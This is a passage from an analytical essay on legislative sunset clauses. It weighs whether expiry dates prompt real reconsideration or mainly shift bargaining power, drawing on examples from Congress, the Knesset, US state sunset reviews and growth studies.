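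Even a routine renewal places some burden on its supporters. Lynch reports that in 2011 House members had to vote at least seven times, counting procedural votes, on bills to extend the expiring surveillance powers. Lynch dislikes sunset clauses partly because they put members in this uncomfortable position, but Hamilton would have considered it an advantage. Lynch also concedes that expiry dates push Congress to legislate and lead members to learn about technical programmes that otherwise only a few committees follow. For some new members, a renewal hearing is their introduction to the subject. The burden is lighter when leaders put the renewal in a must-pass bill.

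### Telling a formality from a considered renewal

Even a long run of renewals is weak evidence of how carefully a legislature made them. Suppose a careful legislature, whose laws are mostly good, renews 90 percent of them, while a careless one renews 99 percent. If each decision is independent, the careful legislature has a 35 percent chance of renewing ten laws in a row and the careless one has a 90 percent chance. Ten straight renewals, which may take decades to observe, are therefore only about 2.6 times as likely under the careless legislature.

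Comparing a legislature's decisions with the audit findings is more informative than looking at its renewal rate. For example, two states might each review 40 programmes, with auditors finding serious faults in ten and the legislature renewing 38. The first state might renew all ten faulty programmes unchanged and lose two sound ones because the session ends too early. The second might end two of the faulty programmes and renew six of the other faulty ones with new limits. Only the second legislature seems to have used the audits.

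With a single law there is no such pattern to examine, so the order of events matters more. Evidence and alternatives can shape a renewal only if legislators have them before settling the text. Observers can also judge the review better if some members said beforehand what finding would make them vote no. If the audit then finds this and they vote yes without explaining why, the review probably made little difference to them.

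## The case that expiry dates shift bargaining power more than they prompt review

Legislators can read every audit before a renewal and still treat the vote mainly as something to trade. Once a law has an expiry date, anyone able to hold up the renewal bill can ask for something in return for letting it through, and what they ask for need not relate to how well the law has worked. On this view, renewals may change laws a good deal and so look like genuine reconsideration from outside. Gersen argued that temporary laws help legislators learn, but he thinks politics is the likelier reason for using them.

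### What a temporary law is worth

Gersen starts with the value of a law to a group that benefits from it. Suppose the group gains v in each period and values a gain one period away at δ times the same gain now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the law lasts forever, its value today is v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). If the law is certain to end after n periods, the group counts only the first n terms.

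With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, a permanent law is worth 100 and a law that ends after five periods is worth about 41. But legislatures often renew temporary laws. If each renewal adds five more periods, the value today depends heavily on the odds:

| Chance of renewal at each expiry date | Value of the law today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 90% | 87 |
| 99% | 99 |

Near-certain renewal therefore removes most of the difference in value between a temporary law and a permanent one. A permanent law can also be repealed, and if the chance of that is 2 percent after each period, the law is worth about 85, slightly less than a temporary law with a 90 percent chance of renewal.

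Some earlier scholars assumed that interest groups and politicians both prefer lasting deals. Gersen sees no reason for such a general preference, because a group can offer less for a law it expects to end sooner. Lower prices may also attract smaller groups that could not afford a permanent law. That would make lobbying more diverse, but the total effort spent on it might rise.

In the same example, a committee chair has more leverage over a law that is about to expire than over a permanent one. Suppose the chair can raise the chance of renewal at the coming date from 50 to 90 percent. The renewed law would be worth 87 to the group, so the chair's help is worth about 35, or three and a half periods of benefits. If the law were permanent and the chair threatened it with a repeal bill that had a 2 percent chance of passing, the group would have only about 2 at stake.

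### Control of the agenda

A temporary law puts off much of the work, and Gersen thinks it is almost certainly easier to pass initially than a permanent one. Suppose sponsors need 100 units of effort to pass a permanent law, but 70 to pass a five-year version and another 70 to renew it. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the two rounds together take about 111 units in today's terms. But sponsors who expect to leave office within five years may count only the first 70.

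Legislators who set expiry dates also decide part of what their successors will work on. A 1992 study by Christine DeGregorio, which Gersen cites, found that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. An aide to the House Interior Committee gave the example of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and was about to expire. "So, that's our agenda and it's big," the aide said. Kysar regards this as a form of entrenchment, since one legislature uses up another's time. But the later chairs also benefit, because they can rewrite a law that a whole industry wants to keep.

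Gersen describes the majority that passes a law as choosing between two risks. If it gives an agency broad permanent powers, officials may gradually move the policy away from what Congress intended, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. If it makes the law temporary, officials have to keep Congress content, but the majority risks legislative drift, in which a later Congress with different views rewrites the law.

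Gersen's account therefore predicts that Congress will use expiry dates more under divided government, when it has more reason to distrust the president's officials. It also predicts less use when congressional majorities are unstable, because the coalition that passed a law may be gone by the time it expires. The threat to withhold renewal also has to be believable, as the 2026 bargaining over surveillance under Section 702 would show.

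### Legislatures against governors

State legislators have a particular reason to want this leverage. Baugus and Bose count only three states whose legislators work full time and are paid a full-time salary. Elsewhere, the governor and the agencies know far more than the legislators meant to oversee them. A legislature can threaten to cut an agency's budget, but the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and few people would believe that legislators will cut a whole department's budget to discipline one licensing board. A sunset law lets them threaten the board alone.

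Baugus and Bose adapt a model of bargaining between a king and a council. A simpler version puts policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The legislature wants 30, the governor wants 80, and an agency has drifted to 70. If the agency's law is permanent, the governor can veto any bill that would move policy closer to 30, so policy stays at 70. Suppose instead that the agency will end unless the two sides agree to renew it, and that the governor would accept 35 rather than lose it. The legislature can then pass a renewal at 35 and expect the governor to sign. Policy moves most of the way to what the legislature wanted, although nobody has learned anything about the agency.

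This works only if the legislature is prepared to lose the agency, because the side that minds a lapse less has more bargaining power. If legislators would also rather keep the agency at 70 than lose it, the governor can veto the bill and wait for a better offer.

Baugus and Bose think states end enough boards to make the threat of termination credible. Across 11 states, they found that 104 of 505 reviews had ended in termination. Ohio, which reviewed an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, accounted for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the share was about 11 percent. Texas legislators wanted the state's dental licensing board to work out a compromise with another board, and they let the dental board lapse after it failed to do so. They have also used sunset bills as leverage in wider disputes.

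Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes, but that with sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". This leverage can help a review by giving the legislature evidence it would not otherwise have. And some changes can be explained without bargaining. When Maryland reviewed its board for electrologists, who remove hair permanently with an electric current, it found too few licence holders to justify a separate board and replaced it with a committee under the nursing board.

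Baugus and Bose originally hypothesised that sunset reviews existed mainly, or only, to extract donations and other favours from the regulated professions. They reasoned that lucrative reviews would attract party leaders and produce committees tilted towards the majority. Among 25 states with available information, five had committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole and four involved legislative leaders, but only one state met both conditions. This evidence is indirect, and they did not measure donations. They also argue, sensibly, that a legislature would hardly create a licensing board for one fundraising opportunity every decade.

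### Tax extenders and rent extraction

The suspicion is harder to dismiss in federal tax law. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Tax Extenders* describes how Congress came to renew temporary tax breaks, which became known as extenders, in packages within larger tax or budget bills. The practice grew more regular in the 1990s and 2000s. Kysar reports that fewer than two dozen relatively minor tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s. A congressional staff list covering 2009 to 2020 contained 251, including 69 due to expire in 2010.

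Budget rules explain much of this growth. Congress estimates a bill's cost over a fixed number of years, called the budget window, and its rules may require savings to offset that cost. A tax break that costs $10 billion a year adds $100 billion to a ten-year estimate if it is permanent, but only $10 billion if it lasts one year. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the official ten-year cost projection for the 2017 tax cuts was $1.5 trillion, but would have been $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates.

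Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, calls this a way to bypass budget constraints and enact laws that are permanent in practice. Yin (2009), in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, disagrees, because Congress must count another $10 billion each time it renews the one-year break, so the estimates eventually include the full cost. For a permanent break, they leave out any cost after the first ten years. Kysar replies that Congress can waive its own offset rules, or change the baseline so that renewal appears to cost nothing. Perkins (2016), in *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic*, thinks both sides neglect the faults in the budget process that make temporary provisions attractive. Whoever is right, a date that legislators choose to lower an estimate is a poor guide to when the policy will need review.

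An expiry date may still help legislators with what economists call rent extraction, which means obtaining donations, votes and other favours from interest groups by threatening to take something away. Fred McChesney developed the theory in his 1997 book *Money for Nothing*, which Sidak reviewed in the essay *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*. An expiring tax break suits this purpose well because a legislator can carry out the threat by doing nothing.

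Kysar quotes a lobbyist who said that temporary tax provisions guarantee "someone who will help pay the mortgage". The lobbyist would warn the client that even a six-month extension would be lucky, get a one-year extension from Congress, and take the credit. When an aide asked a member of Congress why the provisions were not permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar also notes that when President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead.

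Limits on campaign donations strengthen the argument. If a company may give a legislator only a limited amount at a time, it can give more in total over several renewals than for one permanent law. The legislator has to stay in office to collect the donations, but Kysar points out that about 95 percent of House members seeking re-election over the previous twenty years had won.

Yin objects that legislators can threaten to repeal or change a permanent law as often as they like, and that they don't need to save old laws for future bargaining because interest groups will always want new ones. In an article from the University of Virginia, Yin also argues that groups should pay less for temporary laws because they are worth less, as Gersen's formula implies.

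Kysar answers that threatening to repeal a law is weaker than threatening to do nothing and let one expire. Kysar also doubts that many groups want new laws enough to pay any one legislator large sums. In 2008, the median senator received only five donations of $5,000 or more from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money. But such donations made up only about 12 percent of the average senator's total from these committees, so small donors may matter more than Kysar's reply suggests. As for the lower price, Kysar thinks businesses that focus on short-term profits may pay more for a series of short deals than for one long one.

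The theory is weaker when everyone knows that Congress will renew a tax break, because the expiry date then threatens nobody and there is little to extract. The lobbyist's story suggests that a client who overestimates the danger will still pay to avoid it. But the quotations are anecdotes and do not establish whether donations rise as an expiry date approaches. Congress also sometimes gives up a useful threat. Gersen notes that it made the low-income housing credit permanent.

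Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's case against temporary laws compelling for tax but too broad as a general rule. That seems right, because a tax break gives a few identifiable firms a benefit they can put a price on, and they can afford lobbyists. A surveillance power or a licensing board leads to different bargains, in which legislators may want policy changes more than money.

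### Whether an expiry date helps a bill pass

Bargaining over an expiry date begins before the law passes. Opponents may accept a temporary version of a bill because it gives them a second chance to oppose it. Supporters may accept one because they expect that, by the expiry date, the law will have beneficiaries who will help defend it, so both sides can think they got the better deal.

In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tested whether expiry dates help bills pass, using bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Simply comparing bills with and without dates would mislead, because sponsors may add a date when a bill is in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children a legislator had, which they assumed affects the choice to include a date but doesn't otherwise affect whether the bill passes. They estimated that including a sunset provision raises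 the likelihood of passage by sixty percent on average, and by about twenty percent for the kind of bill that already had one.

The smaller figure is more relevant to what legislators do. Both figures depend on the assumption about children, which is open to doubt. Members with more children may be older and more senior, for example, and senior members may be better at getting bills passed for reasons unrelated to expiry dates. The study supports the idea that an expiry date can win votes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

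Underhill and Ayres avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read one of 18 versions of a proposed law, about 91 people per version. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of the law.

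Sunset clauses did not raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to support conservative laws. They also made liberals more likely to think that the conservative sponsors meant well and that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Conservatives thought slightly better of liberal sponsors' intentions but were no more willing to support liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, meaning a willingness to compromise that the other side does not return.

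Underhill and Ayres offer several explanations, which they present as hypotheses because they came up with them after seeing the data. For example, liberals may have cared more about reducing overdoses and improving the health of Medicaid patients, or they may be more willing to judge a law by its results. If legislators behave like the respondents, and both parties use sunset clauses equally often and are equally good at securing renewals, conservative laws would accumulate over time.

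Underhill and Ayres therefore consider whether sunset clauses call for debiasing, or helping people correct a predictable error of judgement. They also suggest that liberal legislators who know about the effect might seek compromise in other ways, such as accepting amendments or giving agencies more discretion. Based on the value formula, an opponent who expects a 90 percent chance of renewal could ask whether they would accept the bill as a permanent law, because it will probably last nearly as long as one.

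The experiment measured how citizens judge a text on their own. Legislators can demand other concessions, and they know more about how often Congress renews such laws. The experiment's overall null result is therefore compatible with Fagan and Bilgel's finding. An expiry date that leaves average opinion unchanged can still win over the few members whose votes decide whether a bill passes.

### Where the three views disagree

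The effect of an expiry date on bargaining depends largely on whether a lapse is a real threat. Sceptics can point to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, which reports that legislatures rubber-stamped most of the sunset laws of the 1970s as they expired. Baugus and Bose, however, think occasional terminations are enough to keep agencies attentive. The threat can also work without any terminations if those who depend on the law fear one.

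People who think expiry dates make legislators reconsider laws put great weight on dedicated reviewers. The Archbridge Institute recommends investing in measures of outcomes and costs so that reviews can identify specific inefficiencies. If this works, legislators should follow the findings even when those findings are inconvenient for the majority, whereas if bargaining dominates, they will quote a report only when it helps their side. A sceptic would expect the report to make little difference.

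It is also hard to tell whether legislators respond to expiry dates or to disclosures. A leak, a court ruling or a scandal may persuade them that a law needs changing, and the expiry date may affect only when they change it. The best evidence that the date itself prompts review would be a serious revision with no recent disclosure behind it. A disclosure that led to the same revision of a permanent law would suggest that the date was unnecessary. Under the bargaining view, the two work together because critics can use the disclosure to argue for changes and the approaching date to bargain for them by withholding their votes for renewal.

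A law can lapse because negotiations over its renewal failed, even if the legislature has not rejected it. Each side may prefer some renewal to none and still hold out too long. Gersen cites a newspaper account that instead attributed the end of the assault weapons ban in 2004 to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. That political defeat is little evidence of whether the ban had worked.

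The views also differ on how much the form of the vote matters. Hamilton's argument depends on a separate, public vote. A sceptic would reply that members can cast a separate vote without giving the law much thought. Those who see renewal as bargaining say that deals are often made by combining several renewals into one package. A member may vote for fifty tax breaks to save one of them, and the recorded vote will not show which one.

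## How often temporary laws expire, and what studies across states find

An expiry date puts no pressure on anyone if the legislature always renews the law. One of the few careful counts of what happens to temporary laws covers Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and appears in legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018). Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit extended the count to June 2018 in *The Finest Hour of Temporary Provisions?* (2019, in Hebrew). Most of the laws they followed closely expired, but many of these were meant to end anyway, and members voting on renewals often had little evidence to go on.

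### Temporary laws in the Knesset

Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit counted every law the Knesset had passed since February 1949 that had "temporary provision" in its title. Under Israel's drafting guide, temporary laws should carry this label, so they could be counted without interpreting the text. The count misses a few laws that end on a set date but lack the label, so the true totals are slightly higher.

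Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth (2013 to 2015), according to Bar-Siman-Tov's summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. The Knesset passed 23 temporary laws in its first decade and 172 in its seventh, which was still under way when the count ended. The pandemic pushed the share far higher. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, reported that 50 of the 74 laws passed in the first eight months of the twenty-third Knesset were temporary.

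Governments propose temporary laws more often than individual Knesset members do. In each Knesset from the sixteenth to the twentieth, between 78.5 and 92.3 percent of temporary laws began as government bills, although members' own bills produced roughly half of all legislation. From the twelfth Knesset to the twentieth, 86.9 percent of temporary government bills became law, compared with 67.3 percent of all government bills. That fits Fagan and Bilgel's American finding that an expiry date helps a bill pass, but governments may also use temporary laws for urgent business that would have passed anyway.

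Bar-Siman-Tov closely read 68 temporary laws to find out what happened after enactment, without claiming that they were representative. By March 2016, 53 of them had expired and 15 were still in force. Their average life was five years. The Knesset or the government had extended 30 of them at least once, and about 20 of those more than once. Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that temporary legislation may be a useful way to end policies, contrary to the common belief that such laws hardly ever expire.

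Establishing which laws had expired required checking each law's expiry clause. That check found 15 of the 68 still in force, while the Knesset's own database listed 23 and a commercial database listed 18. Expired laws can stay in the statute book, and sometimes a ministry wants them to. In 2011 Moshe Gafni, who chaired the finance committee, wanted to repeal an expired law that had cut an allowance for public employees, but the finance ministry wanted to leave it in place. Gafni suspected that the ministry hoped to revive the cut one day by changing the date, so that ministers could tell interviewers they had only extended an existing law.

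The high expiry rate is less surprising given what the laws were for. The Knesset passed 27 of the 68 to meet a need it considered temporary, such as an economic crisis, and another 10 for a single event, such as one election. It had no need to reconsider a campaign finance rule once the election was over. But even if all 37 of these laws expired, at least 16 of the other 31 must have expired too.

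A temporary law can also end because the legislature makes its policy permanent. In 2006 the Knesset passed a stopgap law on the detention of security suspects, to last until a general counter-terrorism law was ready. In late 2007 the government asked for another 18 months. The committee gave it three years, because members could see that the bill would not be ready and did not want to be asked again so soon. The Knesset passed the general law in 2016, so it would be misleading to count the stopgap as a policy that ended.

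### Renewals with little evidence

Bar-Siman-Tov found little evidence that the Knesset uses temporary laws the way supporters often present them, as experiments in which the legislature tries a policy, measures the results and then decides. Of the 68 laws, 59 had no clause requiring an evaluation. Even of the 12 that the Knesset expressly passed as experiments, only half required one. The jury that gave an earlier version of the work ECPR's 2016 Giandomenico Majone Prize, a European prize for research on regulation, took the findings to mean that temporary laws mainly help to get controversial or urgent policies passed.

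One of the experiments let young men do voluntary national service. The 2001 law did not say what would count as success. When it came up for renewal in 2004, the government said the programme had succeeded but asked to keep it temporary. The welfare ministry's lawyer wanted to keep reviewing its cost. A finance ministry official said the government had measured only the volunteers' satisfaction, and that too many were dropping out. The committee's chair accused the finance ministry of inventing a new test to avoid a permanent commitment to pay. The committee extended the law under protest, and the Knesset made it permanent two years later.

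The Knesset repeatedly renewed a harsher law on even less evidence. In 2003, during the second Palestinian uprising, it passed a one-year law that stopped most Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. Some members said they would have opposed it as a permanent law. By June 2018 the Knesset had amended it or approved an extension 19 times. The government could extend it by order, with a single vote of the full Knesset and no committee stage. When a member asked during the 2009 debate how many humanitarian exceptions the interior minister had approved in the past year, the minister did not remember. A Supreme Court judge later cited that debate as evidence that the Knesset had examined the extensions poorly.

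Israel's ban on human cloning shows how much the quality of review can vary under the same law. The Knesset passed it as a five-year moratorium after scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, so that the public could debate the subject and an expert committee could follow the science. At the first renewal, the chair of the Knesset's science committee, Meli Polishuk-Bloch, complained that the experts had not told legislators about their discussions, and that legislators were hearing about gaps in the law only as it was about to expire. A legal adviser told the committee that the deadline was part of the problem, because it forced members to debate in a hurry without the information they needed. Later renewals went better. In 2016 scientists explained new cloning techniques to the committee, and the Knesset widened the ban to cover them.

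The law with the best provision for review, a 2013 law regulating the book trade, was repealed without a proper review. It was passed as a three-year trial and required an advisory committee to report every year on prices, competition and the variety of books. A new culture minister, Miri Regev, opposed the law and appointed another committee to examine it. That committee recommended letting the trial finish, with some changes, but Regev had the law repealed before the three years were up. The Knesset committee handling the repeal received the findings an hour before its meeting, and only after an opposition member had pressed for them. Three years earlier, as chair of a different committee, Regev had complained that a last-minute request to extend a law on public drinking was turning the Knesset into a "rubber stamp".

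Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit object to how the book law ended, but do not say whether it deserved to survive. The Knesset cases therefore suggest that legislators can reconsider a law poorly even when there is a real chance it will lapse. In the same interview with Kotler Hadari, Bar-Siman-Tov said renewals are easy partly because members tell themselves that the Knesset has already approved the law once, so they need less persuading to approve it again.

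### Two American laws that Congress let expire

The independent counsel law, which let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials, lapsed twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Provisions* records that Congress did not renew it by the end of 1992 but revived it in 1994. It lapsed for good on 30 June 1999. After that, the attorney general could appoint special counsels instead, but had ultimate control over their investigations, according to the Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002).

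Congress examined the independent counsel law thoroughly before it lapsed for the second time. The record published by the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *The Future of the Independent Counsel Act* (1999), covers five hearings between February and April. At the last one, the committee heard from the judges who appointed the counsels and from Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel who had investigated President Clinton (Thompson, 1999, *Opening Statement of Chairman Fred Thompson*). Starr told the senators not to renew the law under which he held office. In *Statement of Kenneth Starr*, he quoted a former attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, who called the law "hopelessly flawed" and beyond repair. Attorney General Janet Reno and some Democrats also opposed renewal, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Starr to Oppose Prosecutor Law Renewal*.

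But Congress never formally decided to end the independent counsel law. The Federalist Society's *The Independent Counsel*, written as the law was ending, notes that Congress had held several hearings but taken no action, although senators had proposed rival bills to reform the law. By the test in the first section, this still looks like genuine reconsideration. Members heard new evidence from people who had used the law, they had alternatives, and the law's revival in 1994 shows that renewal was possible. Not having to vote may have made the decision easier, since a member who voted to repeal the law could have been accused of protecting corrupt officials.

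It is less clear that the expiry date caused the rethinking. The Federalist Society counted 20 publicly named independent counsels in 21 years, seven of whom investigated members of the Clinton administration. It said the investigation of the president had led both parties to see the law's faults. Even without an expiry date, the same investigation might have led to a repeal bill. George Gekas, chairing a U.S. House hearing, said members had decided to wait for Starr's investigation to finish before considering renewal. The expiry date then limited how much longer they could wait.

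The end of the federal assault weapons ban in 2004 is harder to interpret as a judgement on the law. Gersen cites a House bill of May 2003 that would have made the ban permanent, so Congress had a proposal for well over a year before the ban ended, and the lapse was not an oversight. But renewal needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and any one of them could block it. The lapse therefore doesn't show that most members wanted the ban to end, let alone that they thought it had failed.

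In both cases, the law expired even though its supporters wanted to keep it. Laws passed by Congress with a sunset clause therefore face a real risk of expiring, at least when they are controversial.

### Spending authorizations that expire while the money continues

For many federal programmes, expiry has little immediate effect, because Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorization of appropriations runs out. The authorization is only guidance to the spending committees on how much money lawmakers have in mind, and the law that created the programme may stay in force without it.

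The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (August 2026) identified 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. Congress had nevertheless provided $494 billion for 2026 in appropriations associated with 512 of them. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire before the end of the year. The office's report for fiscal year 2024 had found 1,264 expired authorizations, of which 491 were associated with $516 billion. The number of expired authorizations therefore rose by 14 percent in two years, while the money associated with them fell slightly. The office estimated in 2024 that 49 percent of the expired authorizations had lapsed at least ten years earlier, and the oldest had expired in 1980.

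House and Senate rules are supposed to discourage appropriations that lack a current authorization, and may stop members from considering them. But the two chambers have often suspended or waived these rules, which allows such appropriations to proceed. A committee that does not reauthorize a programme therefore need not fear that the programme will close.

The spending committees still consider these programmes' budgets every year, but they mostly decide how much to spend, and an agency may still be working under instructions that Congress wrote decades ago. Adler and Walker hoped regular reauthorization would solve this problem. The 1,447 programmes may not all still be running. The office found no 2026 money for 935 of the expired authorizations. Some of those programmes may have ended, and others may draw on funds that it did not identify.

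### Sunset laws and economic growth in the American states

If sunset reviews remove wasteful agencies and outdated rules, the benefits might appear in a state's economy. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) looks for such benefits in state data going back to 1963. According to its summary of earlier research, studies had not found that sunset laws improved efficiency or reduced waste, and states with more sunset provisions did not spend less than states with fewer. Those studies were correlational, whereas Jones and Quandt wanted to estimate what the laws had caused.

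The researchers separated three types of sunset law. Agency-based laws end an agency unless the legislature renews it. Rule-based laws do the same for individual regulations. In the executive-led type, the executive branch leads the process, as in Idaho. The researchers used two methods to estimate how a state's economy would have developed without the law.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in states that adopt a law with the change in states that don't. Suppose output per head rises from $30,000 to $36,000 in a state that adopts a sunset law, and from $31,000 to $35,000 in states that don't. The estimated effect of the law is the $6,000 gain minus the $4,000 gain, or $2,000. This is right only if the adopting state would also have gained $4,000 without the law. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Jones and Quandt used a conditional version, which requires parallel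 trends only among states that are similar in certain measured ways. Adoption was staggered, meaning that states adopted their laws in different years. Researchers therefore estimate the effect separately for each group of states that adopted in the same year, ideally against states that have no such law yet, and then average the results.

The synthetic control method suits studies of a single state. To study Tennessee, a researcher compares it with a weighted average of other states, perhaps 50 percent one state, 30 percent another and 20 percent a third. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average closely tracks Tennessee before its law changed. If the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect of the change. Researchers usually repeat the exercise for states that did not change their laws, to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

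For agency-based laws, the estimated rise in real output per head was 27 to 60 percent. According to the Archbridge Institute summary, the lower figure equals about $9,000 within ten years of adoption, and the higher one equals $14,000 in 2022 dollars. For rule-based laws, the only robust result was a gain of about $3,000 per head in Tennessee, which adopted its one-year limit on new rules in 1991. The Cicero Institute reports that estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and that Idaho's change was too recent to judge.

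### Whether effects of that size are credible

A gain of 27 percent over ten years means 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American output per head has grown by roughly 2 percent a year over the long run, so the average sunset law would have to double a state's growth rate for a decade. In a state of four million people, an extra $9,000 per head comes to $36 billion a year. The agency reviews seem unlikely to have produced so much, since Baugus and Bose found that terminations were uncommon outside Ohio.

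Reviews can also change agencies that survive, and repealing one bad rule may help an economy more than closing a dozen idle boards, so a modest gain could be plausible. But the figures are unstable. A $9,000 gain described as a 27 percent increase implies a starting point of about $33,000 per head, while $14,000 and 59.8 percent imply about $23,000. Quandt acknowledges in the Archbridge summary that some groups of adopters had smaller or even negative estimates. When Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match, the average effect became meaningfully smaller, which suggests that a subset of states drove the largest estimates.

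So many states adopted sunset laws within a few years of each other that any estimate of the laws' effects ten years later has to compare a large group of adopters with a small and possibly unusual group of other states.

Oil prices are an obvious rival explanation. The Mercatus Center's list of states with sunset laws in 2010 includes Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming. Oil prices soared in the 1970s, as the laws were spreading, and collapsed in the mid-1980s. In an oil state that adopted a law in the late 1970s, output would have risen quickly for some years and then fallen back, whether or not the state reviewed any agencies. Jones and Quandt found that the gains from sunset laws tended to taper off after about five years. The conditional version of their assumption removes the effect of oil only if the measured characteristics capture how much each state depended on it.

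The Tennessee estimate is more believable because it is smaller and lasted throughout the period studied. But a comparison based on one state cannot separate the effect of the 1991 law from that of anything else that changed in Tennessee and not in its synthetic twin, such as a new industry or a tax reform. Testing several states also makes a false finding more likely. If a method has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect where none exists, applying it to three unrelated states gives a 14 percent chance of at least one false finding. It is also puzzling that Tennessee's estimated gain is a third of the average that the agency-based laws supposedly produced, since the Cicero Institute calls the state's design uniquely stringent. Tennessee already had agency reviews, so its $3,000 may be an addition to an earlier gain, but that would make the total larger and harder to believe.

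Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which had already promoted such laws in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) before the study appeared. Jones works at a company called Vulcan Technologies. The institute announced the results with the words "The Evidence Is In", although Quandt's own summary for Archbridge is much more cautious. These affiliations don't make the estimates wrong. The article appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, and its data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis without the oil states. Until someone does, the study is reasonable evidence that some sunset laws may have helped some state economies, but weak evidence of how much.

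Russell Sobel and John Dove compared regulatory reviews in all 50 states in 2012. The John Locke Foundation reports that they found little evidence that a state's overall level of regulation depended on whether the attorney general, another executive office, the legislature or an independent body did the reviewing. This gives little support to the expectation that independent reviewers cut more rules, but the overall level of regulation doesn't show whether they cut the right ones.

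### Why expiry rates and growth do not measure deliberation

A tally of policies that legislatures stopped doesn't show how closely they examined each one. Israel's book law and the American independent counsel law both ended and would count equally, but senators held five hearings on the independent counsel law, while the Knesset committee had an hour with the findings on the book law. The scrutiny before renewals varies just as much. The Knesset renewed the cloning ban in 2016 after scientists had explained what it failed to cover, and it extended the law on Palestinian spouses in 2009 although the minister could not give basic figures. Counts of abolished agencies in Texas also don't show how closely legislators examined each case.

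A high expiry rate still matters because it makes the threat of lapse believable, but the rate depends heavily on which laws a legislature chooses to make temporary. If the Knesset put its rules for single elections in a permanent statute instead of temporary laws, its expiry rate would fall, even though members would be treating every other law as before.

Economic growth is a less direct measure of how carefully legislators review a law. Legislators might spend months reviewing a nursing board, find that it protects patients, and renew it with no visible effect on the state's output. Others might close useful boards without reading the audits. Output might then rise for a few years because businesses paid less in fees, and the harm to patients might never appear in the figures.

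Even a reliable estimate of growth would not settle whether sunset clauses make legislators genuinely reconsider laws. Jones and Quandt suggest that sunset laws bring a one-time gain, as legislators clear out a backlog of agencies and rules that no longer serve much purpose. Quandt adds that agencies then learned how to survive reviews, which became routine. The gains may therefore have faded because legislators stopped looking closely, but they would also have faded if legislators kept looking just as closely and found less to remove.

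## Reviews by the Colorado and Texas sunset bodies

Members of the Knesset often voted on renewals without knowing how the law had worked. Colorado and Texas try to avoid this by having permanent staff study each agency before its expiry date. Colorado passed its sunset law in 1976 and Texas in 1977, so both have records long enough to judge whether staff reviews lead legislators to make a real decision about renewal.

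### How Colorado reviews an agency

The Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform, part of the executive branch's Department of Regulatory Agencies, conducts the state's sunset reviews. As the Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* explains, the review office must report by 15 October of the year before an agency is due to end. It recommends whether to keep the agency and proposes any changes to the law. The legislature's lawyers then draft a bill containing all these recommendations.

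A legislative committee holds a public hearing the following year. An analyst usually presents the report first, then the head of the agency responds, and then members of the profession and other citizens comment (Jackson, 2026, *2026 Legislative Session Sunset Review Hearings*). If the review office wants the agency to continue, it must show the committee that the public needs the agency. The committee can remove or rewrite any recommendation before it decides whether to introduce the bill.

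State law requires the committee to consider whether the conditions that first led the state to regulate have changed, whether a lighter form of regulation would do, and whether the agency settles complaints in the public's interest or the profession's. These questions direct members to evidence and alternatives, as the test in the first section requires.

A committee that wants to end an agency doesn't have to introduce a bill. If no bill passes, the agency has a year after its expiry date to wind up its affairs, and it must refund part of the fee for any licence that would have run beyond that year. Legislators can renew an agency for up to 15 years, but they can't renew several agencies in one bill, which makes it harder to trade one renewal for another as Congress does with tax breaks.

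The main weakness of this arrangement is that the review office belongs to the department that contains most of the agencies it reviews. In 2025 the office reviewed the department's own Division of Professions and Occupations, which includes many of the state's licensing boards. Under Colorado Statutes' *Cost of reports* (2026), other departments pay for reviews of their programmes. The review office may know the agencies well, but a legislative auditor would have less reason to protect them.

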